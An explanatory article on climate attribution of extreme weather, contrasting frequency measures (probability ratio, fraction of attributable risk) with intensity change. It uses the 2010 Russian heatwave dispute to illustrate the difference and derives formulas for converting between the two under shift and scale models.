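# Frequency attribution and intensity attribution of extreme events

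## What do the two measures say about an extreme event?

Extreme event attribution estimates how much human-caused climate change altered a particular heatwave, rainstorm, drought or hurricane. Researchers compare the event in today's climate with the same kind of event in a world without human greenhouse gas emissions, and can express the difference in two ways. Frequency attribution gives the change in how often an event that large occurs, such as a heatwave becoming four times as likely. Intensity attribution gives the change in how large an event of that rarity is, such as the heatwave becoming 2°C hotter. The US National Academies, in *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), rated confidence in the results highest for extreme heat and cold and lowest for phenomena that depend on small-scale processes, such as thunderstorms and tornadoes.

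Researchers ask how much more likely climate change made an extreme event, and how much more intense. After a disaster, people usually ask whether climate change caused it, which the climate scientist Andrew Dessler calls a bad way to think about the problem in a textbook chapter he posted in draft in July 2026. Stationary high-pressure systems produce heatwaves, and hurricanes form over warm ocean water, with or without human influence. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) raised the same objection in the first formal attribution study, *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*. They called simple causation an "ill-posed question" because almost any such event might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate. But answering "no" would also mislead, since warming can raise the odds of a heatwave and make it hotter.

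Both questions have numerical answers, whether or not the event is unprecedented. A hotter day in the nineteenth century therefore doesn't rule out a role for climate change in a recent heatwave, though people often argue that it does. Dessler uses Houston as an example. A 39°C day was possible there in the 1970s, though very unlikely, and that possibility has no bearing on whether warming made a recent 37°C day more likely or hotter.

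### The terms and their formulas

Every attribution study compares the factual climate, which is the world as it is, with a counterfactual climate, which is the same world without the cause under study. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it. They may run climate models with carbon dioxide and other human influences set to pre-industrial values, or use measurements from a period when human influence was small. Another common method is to fit a statistical distribution to a long weather record, let it vary with global mean temperature, and evaluate it at today's temperature and at a cooler one. The fit alone cannot separate global warming from local influences such as irrigation or air pollution, which is one reason researchers repeat the analysis in climate models.

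Analysts have to reduce the event to a single number, such as the lowest minimum temperature of the year at one Chicago weather station or the highest three-day rainfall along the US Gulf Coast. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes how World Weather Attribution, a group that analyses disasters within days or weeks, does this. The value the real event reached usually serves as the threshold, and the study covers all events at least that severe. The choice of area, duration and season affects the answer a good deal. The event will look very rare if analysts pick the place and number of days for which the weather was most unusual, but it may look fairly ordinary if they pick the area where people suffered the damage.

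The exceedance probability is the chance that an event at least as large as the threshold occurs in a stated period. Its symbol is p₁ in the factual climate and p₀ in the counterfactual climate. The return period is one divided by the yearly exceedance probability, so an event with a 1% yearly chance is a 100-year event. The return period is an average, so a 100-year event does not occur exactly once every century. If the climate were steady and years were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a century would be about 63%. World Weather Attribution estimated a return period of about 1,000 years in today's climate for the UK's maximum temperature on 19 July 2022, when the country first passed 40°C. The return level is the size of event that has a given return period.

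Three formulas then carry most of the subject.

Probability ratio: PR = p₁ / p₀, with the same threshold in both climates.

Fraction of attributable risk: FAR = 1 − p₀ / p₁, which equals 1 − 1/PR.

Intensity change: ΔI = x₁(T) − x₀(T), where x₁(T) and x₀(T) are the factual and counterfactual return levels for the same return period T.

Some authors call the probability ratio the risk ratio or relative risk. Philip and colleagues avoid those names because they reserve "risk" for the total impact of an event, which also depends on how many people are exposed to it and how vulnerable they are.

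The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* (2025) estimates that the chance of the year's hottest day exceeding 35°C at London's Heathrow airport was 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025. If 1975 stands in for the counterfactual, the probability ratio is about 9, the FAR is 0.89, and the return period falls from 22 years to less than two and a half. In the observed record, the temperature passed 35°C in one year out of 32 between 1960 and 1991 and in six years out of 33 between 1992 and 2024, a ratio of just under 6. The two ratios need not agree, because the model-based estimate compares two single years, whereas the counts average over periods of about three decades. With only seven hot years in the record, one more or one fewer would also change the observed ratio noticeably. Both comparisons leave out any warming that happened before they start.

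The FAR expresses the probability ratio on a different scale. Ratios of 2, 4, 10 and 100 give FARs of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99, so large ratios have FARs close to 1 even when they differ greatly. A FAR of 0.75 means that, on average, three out of every four events above the threshold are in excess of what the counterfactual climate would have produced, though nobody can identify which three. It does not mean that climate change supplied three quarters of the heat or rain in any one event.

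Neither form of frequency attribution measures how common the event is. The Royal Statistical Society points out that an exceedingly rare event can remain exceedingly rare after its chance has doubled. If a hypothetical 2,000-year event becomes a 1,000-year event, the probability ratio is 2, and the yearly chance rises from 0.05% to 0.1%. Readers need the factual return period as well as the ratio to know how often to expect the event.

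Analysts express an intensity change in physical units or as a percentage, depending on how they think the cause moves the distribution. In a shift model, the cause adds a constant to every value, so the change is naturally given in units such as degrees Celsius. In a scale model, it multiplies every value by a constant, so a percentage fits better. Philip and colleagues assume a shift for temperature and scaling for rain and wind. Scaling keeps rainfall from going below zero and matches the physics, because the moisture that air can hold grows roughly exponentially with temperature. *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (Haufs, Bücher and Schröter, 2026) expresses the intensity change as a proportion of the counterfactual return level, which is the percentage form.

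### One hot day, read in two directions

Dessler uses the example of a 38°C day in a hypothetical city resembling Houston. He plots the share of days near each temperature as two curves, one for the present climate and one for a climate without human influence. The present-day curve peaks at 17% of days, around 35°C. The curve without human influence is centered a few degrees cooler.

To find how much more likely the day became, he holds the temperature at 38°C and compares the heights of the curves. About 6% of days are near 38°C in the present climate and about 1.5% in the counterfactual. The ratio is 4, which gives a FAR of 0.75. To find how much hotter the day became, he holds the probability at 6% and moves left from the present-day curve to the counterfactual one, which he meets at 36°C. An equally unusual day would have been 36°C without climate change, so climate change made the day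 2°C warmer.

The formal definitions use exceedance curves, which count every day at or above a temperature instead of only the days near it. The horizontal axis shows temperature, and the vertical axis shows the chance of reaching at least that temperature. The factual and counterfactual curves both start high on the left, where nearly every day is hot enough to count, and fall towards zero on the right. The factual curve lies to the right of the counterfactual one.

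A vertical line dropped from the factual curve at 38°C crosses the counterfactual curve lower down, and dividing the upper height by the lower one gives the probability ratio. A horizontal line drawn left from the same starting point meets the counterfactual curve at a cooler temperature, and the length of that line is the intensity change. Philip and colleagues describe the two measures as corresponding to each other wherever probability falls as intensity rises, which is the usual case.

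Counting days at or above a temperature, instead of days near it, changes the ratio. In a constructed version of the example, the factual and counterfactual distributions are bell curves of equal width that peak at 35°C and 33°C, each at a height of 17%. About 10% of days are at or above 38°C in the factual climate and about 1.7% in the counterfactual, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio for days near 38°C is roughly 4. The intensity change is 2°C either way, because shifting a distribution along the temperature axis shifts its exceedance curve by the same amount. Comparing published ratios therefore requires knowing whether they refer to days "at" a temperature or days "at or above" it.

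The ratio also depends heavily on which temperature the analyst picks. On Dessler's curves, 42°C days rise from 0.013% to 0.19% of all days, a ratio of about 15. Near the average, the ratio is close to 1. Some temperatures are so high that the counterfactual climate could not have produced them; for these, p₀ is zero, the ratio is infinite and the FAR is 1. For temperatures well below average, such as 27°C, Dessler finds ratios below 1 because he counts days near that temperature, which have become rarer. The chance of a day at or above 27°C cannot fall when the whole distribution shifts up. In a pure shift model, the intensity change is the same at all these temperatures, so "2°C hotter" describes both mild and extreme days even though their ratios differ.

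Dessler repeats the exercise with real measurements from Houston, comparing daily maximum temperatures in the 1970s with those of 2016–2025. A day with a maximum of 37°C became about 6.5 times as likely, or equivalently 2.3°C hotter. He attributes much of the change, though not necessarily all, to climate change. Days above 40°C occurred in the recent decade but not in the 1970s, and he concludes that they would be virtually impossible without climate change. Ten years is a short record for that conclusion, since a rare event can easily not occur in a given decade.

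### Where the measures came from

Frequency attribution came first, and it began with a flood in January 2003. The River Thames was about 30 centimetres from the kitchen door of Myles Allen, an Oxford climate scientist, while a representative of the UK's Met Office explained on the radio that nobody could attribute this particular flood to past greenhouse gas emissions (Tandon, 2024, *Q&A*). In *Liability for climate change*, a commentary in Nature, Allen (2003) asked whether such attribution would always be impossible in principle or was only impossible at the time. The interest was partly legal, and Nature printed the commentary with a summary line about whether it will ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate.

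The method proposed for frequency attribution came from epidemiology, where researchers often cannot establish which patients would have fallen ill anyway but can measure how much an exposure raised the risk. *Making sense of the question*, an Oxford University lecture slide, summarises the method, which treats weather events as indivisible, like deaths, and calculates the fraction of the risk attributable to the external driver. The analogy suits frequency attribution but doesn't cover intensity, because a death either happens or does not, whereas a heatwave can happen with or without the driver and be 2°C hotter with it.

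Within months, Europe had a test case in the summer of 2003, which was probably its hottest since at least 1500. Tandon gives about 20,000 excess deaths, while Physics Today's *Connecting extreme weather events to climate change* gives more than 70,000. Stott and colleagues studied the temperature, not the deaths. They took the mean summer temperature over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean and set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average, which only 2003 had exceeded since 1851. They used a climate model to estimate the chance of exceeding that threshold with and without human influence, and concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk.

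"At least doubled" was the cautious end of the estimate. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported the study's mean FAR as 0.75, which corresponds to a fourfold increase. It also noted that the result depended heavily on the study's set-up. The study averaged over a whole season and much of a continent, so it did not cover shorter, more local periods of heat. It also assumed that summers had become warmer without becoming more variable. There was some evidence of a weak increase in European summer variability between 1961 and 2004, which could itself have made an extreme summer more likely.

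Researchers now routinely calculate the intensity change as well. *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that World Weather Attribution developed. For each observational record, and for each climate model that reproduces the relevant extremes well enough, the group calculates a probability ratio and an intensity change for the same amount of global warming, each with a 95% confidence interval. It then combines the probability ratios into one overall estimate and the intensity changes into another. Haufs and colleagues call such estimates standard outputs of operational attribution studies.

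The two measures can give different impressions of the same event. Tandon cites a study that found climate change had made the 2019 summer heatwave in France 1.5–3°C hotter and about 100 times more likely. Readers might think the effect modest if they saw only the temperature increase, or think climate change accounted for nearly all of the heat if they saw only the change in likelihood. Scientists had already drawn similarly opposed conclusions about the 2010 Russian heatwave.

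## How could one heatwave be both mostly natural and mostly due to warming?

In July 2010 a high-pressure system stayed over western Russia for weeks. Meteorologists call such a system a block, because it keeps out the storms and cool air that would normally cross the region. Western Russia had its warmest July since at least 1880, and the heat lasted into August. *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) puts the toll at 55,000 deaths, a 25% fall in annual crop production and more than $15 billion in economic losses.

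By then, one research group had judged the heatwave mainly natural. Another had estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without warming, and said that this contradicted the first group's conclusion.

### The case for natural variability

In *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011) started with July temperatures in a large box of western Russia, roughly centred on Moscow. The linear trend from 1880 to 2009 was a total fall of 0.1°C, and they found no significant difference between Julys before and after 1945. July 2010 was about 5°C above average, and a trend of roughly zero could not have accounted for much of that.

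They then ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and 50 times each with average conditions for 1971–2000. A block forced by the conditions of 2010 should have appeared in the average of the runs. The average response was weak and had the wrong pattern, although individual runs produced a similar block and similar heat by chance. Forecasts that began in early June 2010 also showed no sign of unusual blocking in July. Forecasts from late June did, but the block had already formed by then.

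Dole and colleagues concluded that natural variability inside the atmosphere was the main cause of the heatwave, and that greenhouse warming was very unlikely to have contributed substantially to its magnitude. That conclusion was about the heatwave's size; they said that 50 runs were too few to judge changes in the odds of extreme heat, and they expected those odds to rise soon. *Natural Variability Main Culprit of Deadly Russian Heat Wave That Killed Thousands* (2011), a press release from CIRES, the institute where several of them worked, put the risk of such a heatwave at under 1% in 2010 and at 10% or more by the end of the century.

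### The case for warming

In *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011) instead estimated how many heat records a warming trend should produce. In a steady climate, records become rarer as a series gets longer. The hundredth year, for example, has a 1 in 100 chance of being the hottest so far. Their Moscow series ran from 1881 to 2009, so without warming, each of its last ten years would have had about a 1 in 125 chance of setting a record. That gives about 0.08 expected records for the decade.

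To estimate the expected number of records with warming, they drew a smooth curve through Moscow's July temperatures, added random year-to-year variation of the observed size, and repeated the simulation 100,000 times. Rahmstorf's published code gives about 0.41 expected records in the last decade, five times as many as in a steady climate. The excess over a steady climate is therefore four-fifths of the expected records, which is where the 80% comes from.

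They were right to leave 2010 itself out of the trend, because that one very hot July changes the result. *Extreme Events Increase With Global Warming* (Painting 2011) gives the probability as 78% for the hundred years ending in 2009 and 88% for the hundred years ending in 2010. Expressed as a ratio, that is an increase from about 4.5 to about 8.

The 80% is an unusual FAR because its threshold varies. A July sets a record if it is hotter than every earlier July, so one that beat the old record by a tenth of a degree would count as much as July 2010 did. "Climate warming" meant only the smoothed local trend, whatever had caused it, as Rahmstorf explained on a supplementary page, *The Moscow heat wave of summer 2010*. Otto and colleagues call the work a partial attribution for that reason.

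People may also mistake a FAR of 0.8 for a statement of confidence, as the National Academies warn in *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016). A researcher can estimate a FAR of 0.8 and still be very unsure of it. Otto and colleagues preferred to say that the probability had increased by a factor of five.

### The reconciliation

Otto and colleagues argued that the two groups had answered different questions and that both answers could be right. Dole and Rahmstorf both reviewed the paper. Its main evidence came from a climate model that volunteers ran on their home computers, about 1,600 times for the 1960s and 1,200 times for the 2000s. This gave the paper far more simulated Julys than Dole and colleagues had.

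The team scored each simulated July on an index that combined the region's temperature with the air pressure pattern above it, because a block shows up in both. They then ranked the scores and divided the number of runs by each July's rank to get its return period, so the 36th highest score out of 1,200 is a 33-year event.

A heatwave as large as the one in 2010 had a return period of 99 years in the 1960s runs and 33 years in the 2000s runs. The probability ratio is therefore 3, and the FAR is 1 − 33/99, or 0.67. By this measure, most of the risk in the 2000s came from the change since the 1960s. In terms of intensity, a 33-year event was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. July 2010 was more than 5°C above the 1960s average, so the change accounted for at most about a fifth of the anomaly and natural variability for the rest. A 1°C shift can triple the probability of such a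 heatwave because so few Julys get close to that temperature.

Weather records gave a similar ratio. Using observations from 1950 to 2009, Otto and colleagues estimated a return period of about 1,000 years if they ignored the warming trend and about 250 years if they included it. The uncertainty is large, with lower bounds of 250 and 90 years respectively. They summarised the increase in frequency as a factor of three to four.

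The agreement is only about the ratio, though. July 2010 was a 250-year event in the recent climate according to the observations, but a 33-year event according to the model, which is a big difference for anyone trying to predict the next one. Even a 250-year event is less remarkable than it sounds, because the researchers picked the region for its heatwave and it covers less than 1% of the world's land. An event that rare could happen somewhere in the world every few years.

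Otto and colleagues' model was 3°C too hot in this region, and its pressure patterns varied too much, so they subtracted the 3°C and rescaled the variation. Since the FAR of a heatwave depends on the threshold, the result also depends on that correction, and they called the result "illustrative only". Their experiment compared two decades, not the present with a world free of human emissions, and they said they had not assessed the share of the risk due to human-caused climate change. The AGU press release, *Russian heat wave had both manmade and natural causes* (2012), made a stronger claim. In it, Neil Massey, one of the team, described the event as "mostly human-induced" in terms of probability.

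### Had western Russia warmed at all?

The reconciliation depends on July temperatures having shifted by about 1°C, but Dole and colleagues had found no shift. Without one, the probability ratio would be 1 and the intensity change would be zero, so warming would have had no effect by either measure. Part of the dispute was therefore about whether temperatures had shifted, which no choice of measure could settle.

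In a blog post, *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), Rahmstorf and Coumou argued that a correction in the temperature data Dole and colleagues had used turned strong July warming in Moscow into slight cooling. The correction was for urban heat, the extra warmth of a growing city. It removed 1.8°C in every month of the year, although Moscow's extra warmth occurs mostly in winter. Satellite data, which don't depend on city weather stations, showed 1.4°C of July warming over a large area around Moscow between 1979 and 2009.

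The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), where Dole worked, replied within days. NOAA's *Ongoing Scientific Assessment of the 2010 Western Russia Heatwave* (2011) covers 17 weather stations in the region with at least 90 years of data. The correction did matter at Moscow, where the raw data show July warming of 0.9°C over 130 years and the corrected data show none. Averaged over the 17 stations, however, both versions show slight cooling, so Moscow was not representative of the region.

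This answers the complaint about urban heat but not the one about dates. A linear trend fitted from 1880 can hide warming that began a century later. NOAA found that all its data sets showed warming between 1979 and 2009, by 0.20 to 0.49°C per decade, or roughly 0.6 to 1.5°C over the period. It still considered it premature to attribute the rise to human influence, because July temperatures vary so much from year to year and the region had warmed at a similar rate early in the twentieth century.

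Much of the disagreement over whether a trend existed comes from whether local temperatures are compared with time or with global mean temperature. Otto and colleagues compared July temperatures since 1950 with global mean temperature and found that the region had warmed 1.9 times as fast as the globe, which was statistically significant. Hauser, Orth and Seneviratne later examined the hottest day of each year, in the supporting information to their 2016 paper on soil moisture. They found that its temperature rise was not significant against time but was significant against global temperature, with a 95% range of 0.14 to 3.62 times the global rate. The comparison with global temperature is the more sensitive test if local warming follows global warming, which is a reasonable assumption.

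By November 2011 the two positions were closer. NOAA accepted that greenhouse gases had probably produced a warming signal and that the analysis supported higher odds of passing a given temperature. It added that the size of the increase depended heavily on how much background warming one assumed. This is a fair objection to the factor of five, which relies on data from a single station. Painting gives the warming since 1979 as 0.72°C per decade at the Moscow station and 0.45°C per decade in the satellite data for the surrounding area.

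The claim about magnitude is much less sensitive to how far the region had warmed. Whether the warming was zero or 1.5°C, most of a 5°C anomaly had another cause. The claim about frequency needs the warming to be real, and its strength depends on how large the warming was. In a January 2013 update, Rahmstorf and Coumou reported that a decade of temperature data from around the world contained five times as many unprecedented heat records as a steady climate would have produced. That supports their method in general, but it cannot show how much western Russia had warmed.

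### The part played by dry soil

The block coincided with a severe drought. Wet soil cools the air as its water evaporates, and once the soil has dried out, more of the sun's energy goes into heating the air. Dole and colleagues thought the dry soil had probably made the heatwave worse, but did not measure the effect.

Hauser, Orth and Seneviratne (2016), in *Role of soil moisture versus recent climate change*, separated the effect of dry soil from that of recent climate change. They simulated the climates of the 1960s and the 2000s, first normally and then with soil moisture fixed at its 2010 level. According to ClimateChangePost's summary, *Europe's extreme heat wave of 2010 not just due to climate change*, dry soil alone made a severe heatwave six times as likely, climate change between the 1960s and the 2000s made it about three times as likely, and the two together made it 13 times as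 likely. Climate change contributed little to the heatwave's magnitude compared with natural variability.

The threefold increase matches the one Otto and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Hauser and colleagues studied the hottest day of the year rather than the July average, and they set their threshold at the level of 1998, the second-hottest year on record but well below 2010. Their model was also 1.75°C off before correction and produced blocks only about half as often as the real atmosphere does.

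Dry soil may matter more in future. *Future equivalent of 2010 Russian heatwave intensified by weakening soil moisture constraints* (Rasmijn, van der Schrier and colleagues, 2018) examines similar weather in a warmer climate where the soil no longer holds enough water to limit the heat. In that climate, temperature extremes over western Russia rose by 8.4°C. Warming would then account for a large part of the heatwave's size as well as its likelihood.

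### What is "mostly" a share of?

A heatwave can be both "mostly natural" and "mostly due to warming" because the two claims are about shares of different totals. The claim about magnitude uses the degrees that warming added as a share of the heatwave's degrees above some baseline. The claim about frequency uses the FAR, which is the share of the yearly chance of passing some threshold that is due to warming. Researchers choose both the baseline and the threshold.

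The share of the heatwave attributed to warming depends partly on the baseline. Otto and colleagues measured from the 1960s average and attributed about a fifth of the anomaly to warming. Measured from the average of the 2000s, the anomaly would be about 4°C, and none of it would count as warming because the baseline already includes the warming. A farmer whose crop fails at 4°C above the 1960s average could measure from that threshold and attribute all of the damaging excess to warming. The long-term average is a sensible baseline because it describes the July that people were used to, but the physics doesn't require it.

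The threshold matters just as much. In a hypothetical example, July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7°C, Painting's figure for Moscow, and warming shifts the whole curve up by 1°C. The table gives both shares for different July temperatures.

| July temperature above the old average | Warming's share of the anomaly | Probability ratio | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 100% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
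| 2°C | 50% | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| 3°C | 33% | 3.1 | 0.68 |
| 5°C | 20% | 5.7 | 0.82 |

For a July 1°C above the old average, warming accounts for all of the anomaly but less than half of the chance. This is the reverse of the 2010 heatwave, which was mostly natural in size and mostly due to warming in frequency. At 2°C the two shares are nearly equal. Beyond that, the gap between them widens as the event becomes more extreme, so the events that attract attribution studies are also the most likely to produce this kind of dispute. Real extremes don't necessarily follow a bell curve, and Otto and colleagues found a probability ratio of 3, not 5.7, for a similar shift and anomaly.

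Another problem with reading a FAR as a share is that shares of a total should add up to one, while the FARs of several causes need not, as the National Academies point out. In the soil moisture results, for example, the sixfold increase from dry soil gives a FAR of 0.83 and the threefold increase from climate change gives a FAR of 0.67, which add up to 1.5. Many of the extra heatwaves needed both causes, so they count towards both figures. A FAR of 0.67 for warming therefore doesn't mean that nature explains only the remaining third of the heatwave, and the block may still have been indispensable.

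## How is one measure converted into the other?

The probability ratio depends on both the intensity change and how quickly the exceedance probability falls as events get larger, which is why about 1°C of warming gave a ratio of 5.7 in the bell-curve example and 3 in Otto and colleagues' model. Anyone who knows how quickly the probability falls can calculate either measure from the other.

### The general rule

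Let S₁(x) and S₀(x) be the chances of an event at least as large as x in the factual and counterfactual climates, respectively. These are the exceedance curves from the hot-day example.

Suppose an event of size x has just happened. Its exceedance probability today is p₁ = S₁(x). By the definition of the intensity change ΔI, an equally rare event in the counterfactual climate would have had size x − ΔI, so S₀(x − ΔI) also equals p₁. The counterfactual chance of the event that happened is p₀ = S₀(x). Dividing p₁ by p₀ gives the conversion:

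PR = S₀(x − ΔI) / S₀(x)

This holds however the cause changed the climate. It requires only the values of the counterfactual curve at the event's actual size and at the size it would have had without the cause.

The rule is easier to use with logarithms. If the vertical axis is logarithmic, the curve's drop between x − ΔI and x is the logarithm of the probability ratio. A drop is a slope times a distance, so

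ln PR = (average steepness of the log curve between x − ΔI and x) × ΔI

Statisticians use the term hazard rate for the steepness, at a single point, of the curve that plots the natural log of exceedance probability against temperature. If the curve falls by 0.7 log units per degree, a 2°C change in intensity gives ln PR = 1.4, or a probability ratio (PR) of about 4. If it falls by 2 log units per degree, a 0.7°C change gives the same ratio.

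Steepness also explains why, in the constructed example, days at 38°C gave a ratio of about 4 while days at or above 38°C gave about 6. *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) shows that the second ratio divided by the first equals the counterfactual curve's steepness divided by the factual curve's. At 38°C, the counterfactual curve is about 1.4 times as steep as the factual curve. The two ratios converge for very large events if the cause only shifts the distribution, the tail has no upper limit, and the tail follows a standard extreme-value form.

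### A formula for the tail

Weather records seldom contain enough extremes to trace the curve directly, so analysts fit a formula to the largest value of each year. The usual choice is the generalised extreme value distribution, or GEV. Its justification is a theorem about maxima that resembles the one about averages and bell curves: under fairly general conditions, the largest of many values approximately follows a GEV. The chance that the year's maximum stays below x is

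F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

and the exceedance probability is one minus this. The location μ sets where the distribution sits, the scale σ sets how spread out it is, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins. For rare events, with z = (x − μ)/σ, the exceedance probability is close to

S(x) ≈ (1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)

The approximation is off by about 0.5% for a 100-year event and about 5% for a 10-year event. Solving it for x gives the return level, x(T) ≈ μ + σ(T^ξ − 1)/ξ.

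When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so each extra unit of size divides the probability by the same factor. The GEV is then called the Gumbel distribution, and the return level becomes μ + σ ln T. A negative ξ gives the tail an upper limit at μ + σ/|ξ|, beyond which the probability is zero. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with exponent a = 1/ξ, which thins so slowly that very large events remain possible. According to *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016), analysts usually find a negative ξ for temperature and a zero or positive ξ for rainfall. Philip and colleagues keep ξ roughly between −0.4 and 0.4 because they regard larger values as unphysical.

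The normal distribution, or bell curve, isn't a member of this family. It often describes averages over a season and a large area well, but Philip and colleagues warn that its tail usually thins faster than the tails of real data. They use it only for moderate extremes.

### Heat: adding a constant

In the shift model, the location μ rises in proportion to the smoothed global mean temperature G, while scale and shape stay fixed. This gives μ = μ₀ + αG, so the shift between the two climates is D = α(G₁ − G₀). Where α is 2, 1.3°C of global warming makes extremes 2.6°C hotter.

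If the factual curve is the counterfactual curve shifted right by D, then S₁(x) = S₀(x − D). Therefore x₁(T) = x₀(T) + D, and the intensity change is D at every return period. The probability ratio is S₀(x − D)/S₀(x), which generally varies with x.

The table shows a constructed example with a shift of one unit of spread. The unit is the standard deviation for the normal tail and the scale parameter for the other two. The bounded tail has the exceedance probability (1 − 0.2z)⁵, which corresponds to a shape parameter of −0.2 and an upper limit of 5.

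| Threshold, in spread units | Ratio, normal tail | Ratio, exponential tail | Ratio, bounded tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 32 |
| 4.5 | 68 | 2.7 | 243 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | infinite |

For the normal tail at a threshold of 3, the factual probability is 2.3% and the counterfactual probability is 0.13%, so the ratio is 17. For the exponential tail, the ratio is e^(−(z − 1))/e^(−z), which is e, or 2.7, at any threshold. For the bounded tail at a threshold of 4, the ratio is 0.4⁵/0.2⁵, which is 2⁵, or 32. For this tail, an event between 5 and 6 can happen only in the factual climate, so the ratio is infinite. Above 6, the event can't happen in either climate, so the ratio is undefined.

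All the ratios in the table describe the same change, a one-unit increase in every extreme. They differ because the steepness of the log curve varies. Hagan (2026), in *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable*, notes that under a fixed shift the ratio rises with the threshold whenever the hazard rate does. The normal curve gets steadily steeper, the exponential curve keeps the same steepness, and the bounded curve becomes infinitely steep at its limit. Hagan gives a mixture of two well-separated kinds of event as an exception, where the hazard rate doesn't always rise. For instance, if thunderstorms bring most of a region's heavy rain and hurricanes bring the very heaviest, the curve could flatten at the rainfall amounts where hurricanes become the main cause.

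*Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tails of distributions are often close to exponential. When they are, and the intensity change is nearly the same for all magnitudes, the probability ratio hardly depends on the exact size of the event, so a rapid study can use a preliminary measurement. The hottest day of the year is an exception because its temperature usually has an upper limit. For the 2018 heat record at De Bilt in the Netherlands, the formula gives an infinite ratio. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues prefer to call such an event extremely unlikely without warming, because an infinite ratio would require the fitted model to be exactly right.

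### The same shift with more or less variability

The probability ratio, PR, depends on the size of the shift relative to the spread, D/σ. In an exponential tail, PR = e^(D/σ), so ΔI = σ ln PR, and a shift of 0.69σ doubles the chance. With a normal tail, the same 1°C increase in heat makes today's 100-year event about 23 times as likely where the standard deviation is 1°C, but only about 4 times as likely where it is 2°C.

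Averaging over a larger area can therefore raise the ratio without more warming, because local ups and downs partly cancel. Kiriliouk and Naveau (2019), in *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory*, give an example with two sites that have identical exponential tails. The average of the two sites exceeds the local 100-year level once in 100 years if they always have the same weather, but only once in 979 years if they are independent.

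In the same example, a shift of one scale unit at both sites makes the average 2.7 times as likely to exceed that level if the sites move together, but 5.9 times as likely if they are independent. The conversion therefore depends on how far extremes coincide across a region. Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution*, found in simulations that a wrong assumption about this affected the results more than a wrong assumption about the tail at each site.

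A ratio also can't be turned back into an intensity change unless the rarity of the event is known. For a GEV tail under a shift, the rare-event formula gives both conversions in terms of today's return period T:

PR = [1 + ξ(D/σ)T^(−ξ)]^(1/ξ)

D = σT^ξ(PR^ξ − 1)/ξ

With a shape of −0.2 and a shift of one scale unit, the ratio is 6.7 for a 10-year event, 33 for a 100-year event and about 2,800 for a 1,000-year event. It becomes infinite at 3,125 years. With a shape of +0.2, the same shift gives ratios of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 for those three events, because the tail is so long that a fixed shift matters less as events become rarer. Converting a ratio to a shift also depends on the event's rarity. With a shape of −0.2, a ratio of 33 means a shift of 1.6 scale units for a 10-year event but only 0.6 for a 1,000-year event.

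Hagan illustrates the conversion with the effect of dry soil in the heatwaves of 2003 and 2010, with the weather pattern held fixed. In a model fitted to hourly temperatures at one place in France, dry soil warmed the hottest hour of the 2003 event by 0.70°C. The probability ratio was 1.02 at a threshold of 31°C, 1.78 at 37°C and 2.4 at 39°C.

A normal distribution with a mean of 35.1°C and a standard deviation of 1.97°C reproduces these numbers. It gives a chance of about 17% of passing 37°C. Lowering the mean by 0.70°C reduces that chance to a little over 9%, a ratio of about 1.8. This shortcut matched all the model's ratios at both sites to within 3%. The close match shows that the model's behaviour is nearly a pure shift, but not that the model has the effect of dry soil right. Hagan concludes that a contribution given as a ratio without its threshold is "underspecified". The shift and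 the spread together give the ratio at any threshold, if the distribution is close to normal and the shift is nearly uniform.

A further simplification, multiplying the shift by the steepness of today's curve at the event, underestimates the ratio when the curve gets steeper further out. In Hagan's results, the logarithm of the ratio is 9% too low at 37°C in France. At the Russian site, where dry soil added 2.9°C, it is 39% too low at 38°C, so the shortcut gives a ratio of about 4 instead of 10.5. The Russian figures are only a rough guide, because the soil was drier than any in the data used to fit the model.

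### Rain: multiplying by a constant

In the scale model, the cause multiplies every value by the same factor k. Philip and colleagues make both location and scale grow exponentially with global temperature, in step with each other:

μ = μ₀ exp(αG/μ₀) and σ = σ₀ exp(αG/μ₀)

The ratio σ/μ and the shape therefore stay constant. The scaling factor between the two climates is k = exp(α(G₁ − G₀)/μ₀). A storm of size x today corresponds to one of size x/k in the counterfactual climate, so S₁(x) = S₀(x/k) and x₁(T) = k·x₀(T). The intensity change is 100(k − 1) per cent at every return period, although the increase in millimetres is greater for larger storms.

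The probability ratio is S₀(x/k)/S₀(x). For a power-law tail, S₀(x) = Cx^(−a), where C is a constant, and both C and x cancel:

PR = C(x/k)^(−a) / (Cx^(−a)) = k^a

If the tail follows a power law with exponent a = 5, 10% more rain makes a given extreme amount 1.1⁵ = 1.6 times as likely. The intensity factor k equals PR^(1/a), where PR is the probability ratio, so doubling the chance takes 15% more rain. The ratio is smaller when the tail is heavier, which means a smaller a. With 10% more rain, it is 2.6 when a is 10 but only 1.3 when a is 3. For the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in 2016, Philip and colleagues quote a 17% increase in intensity and a ratio of 2.8, consistent with a power law with an exponent of about 6.6.

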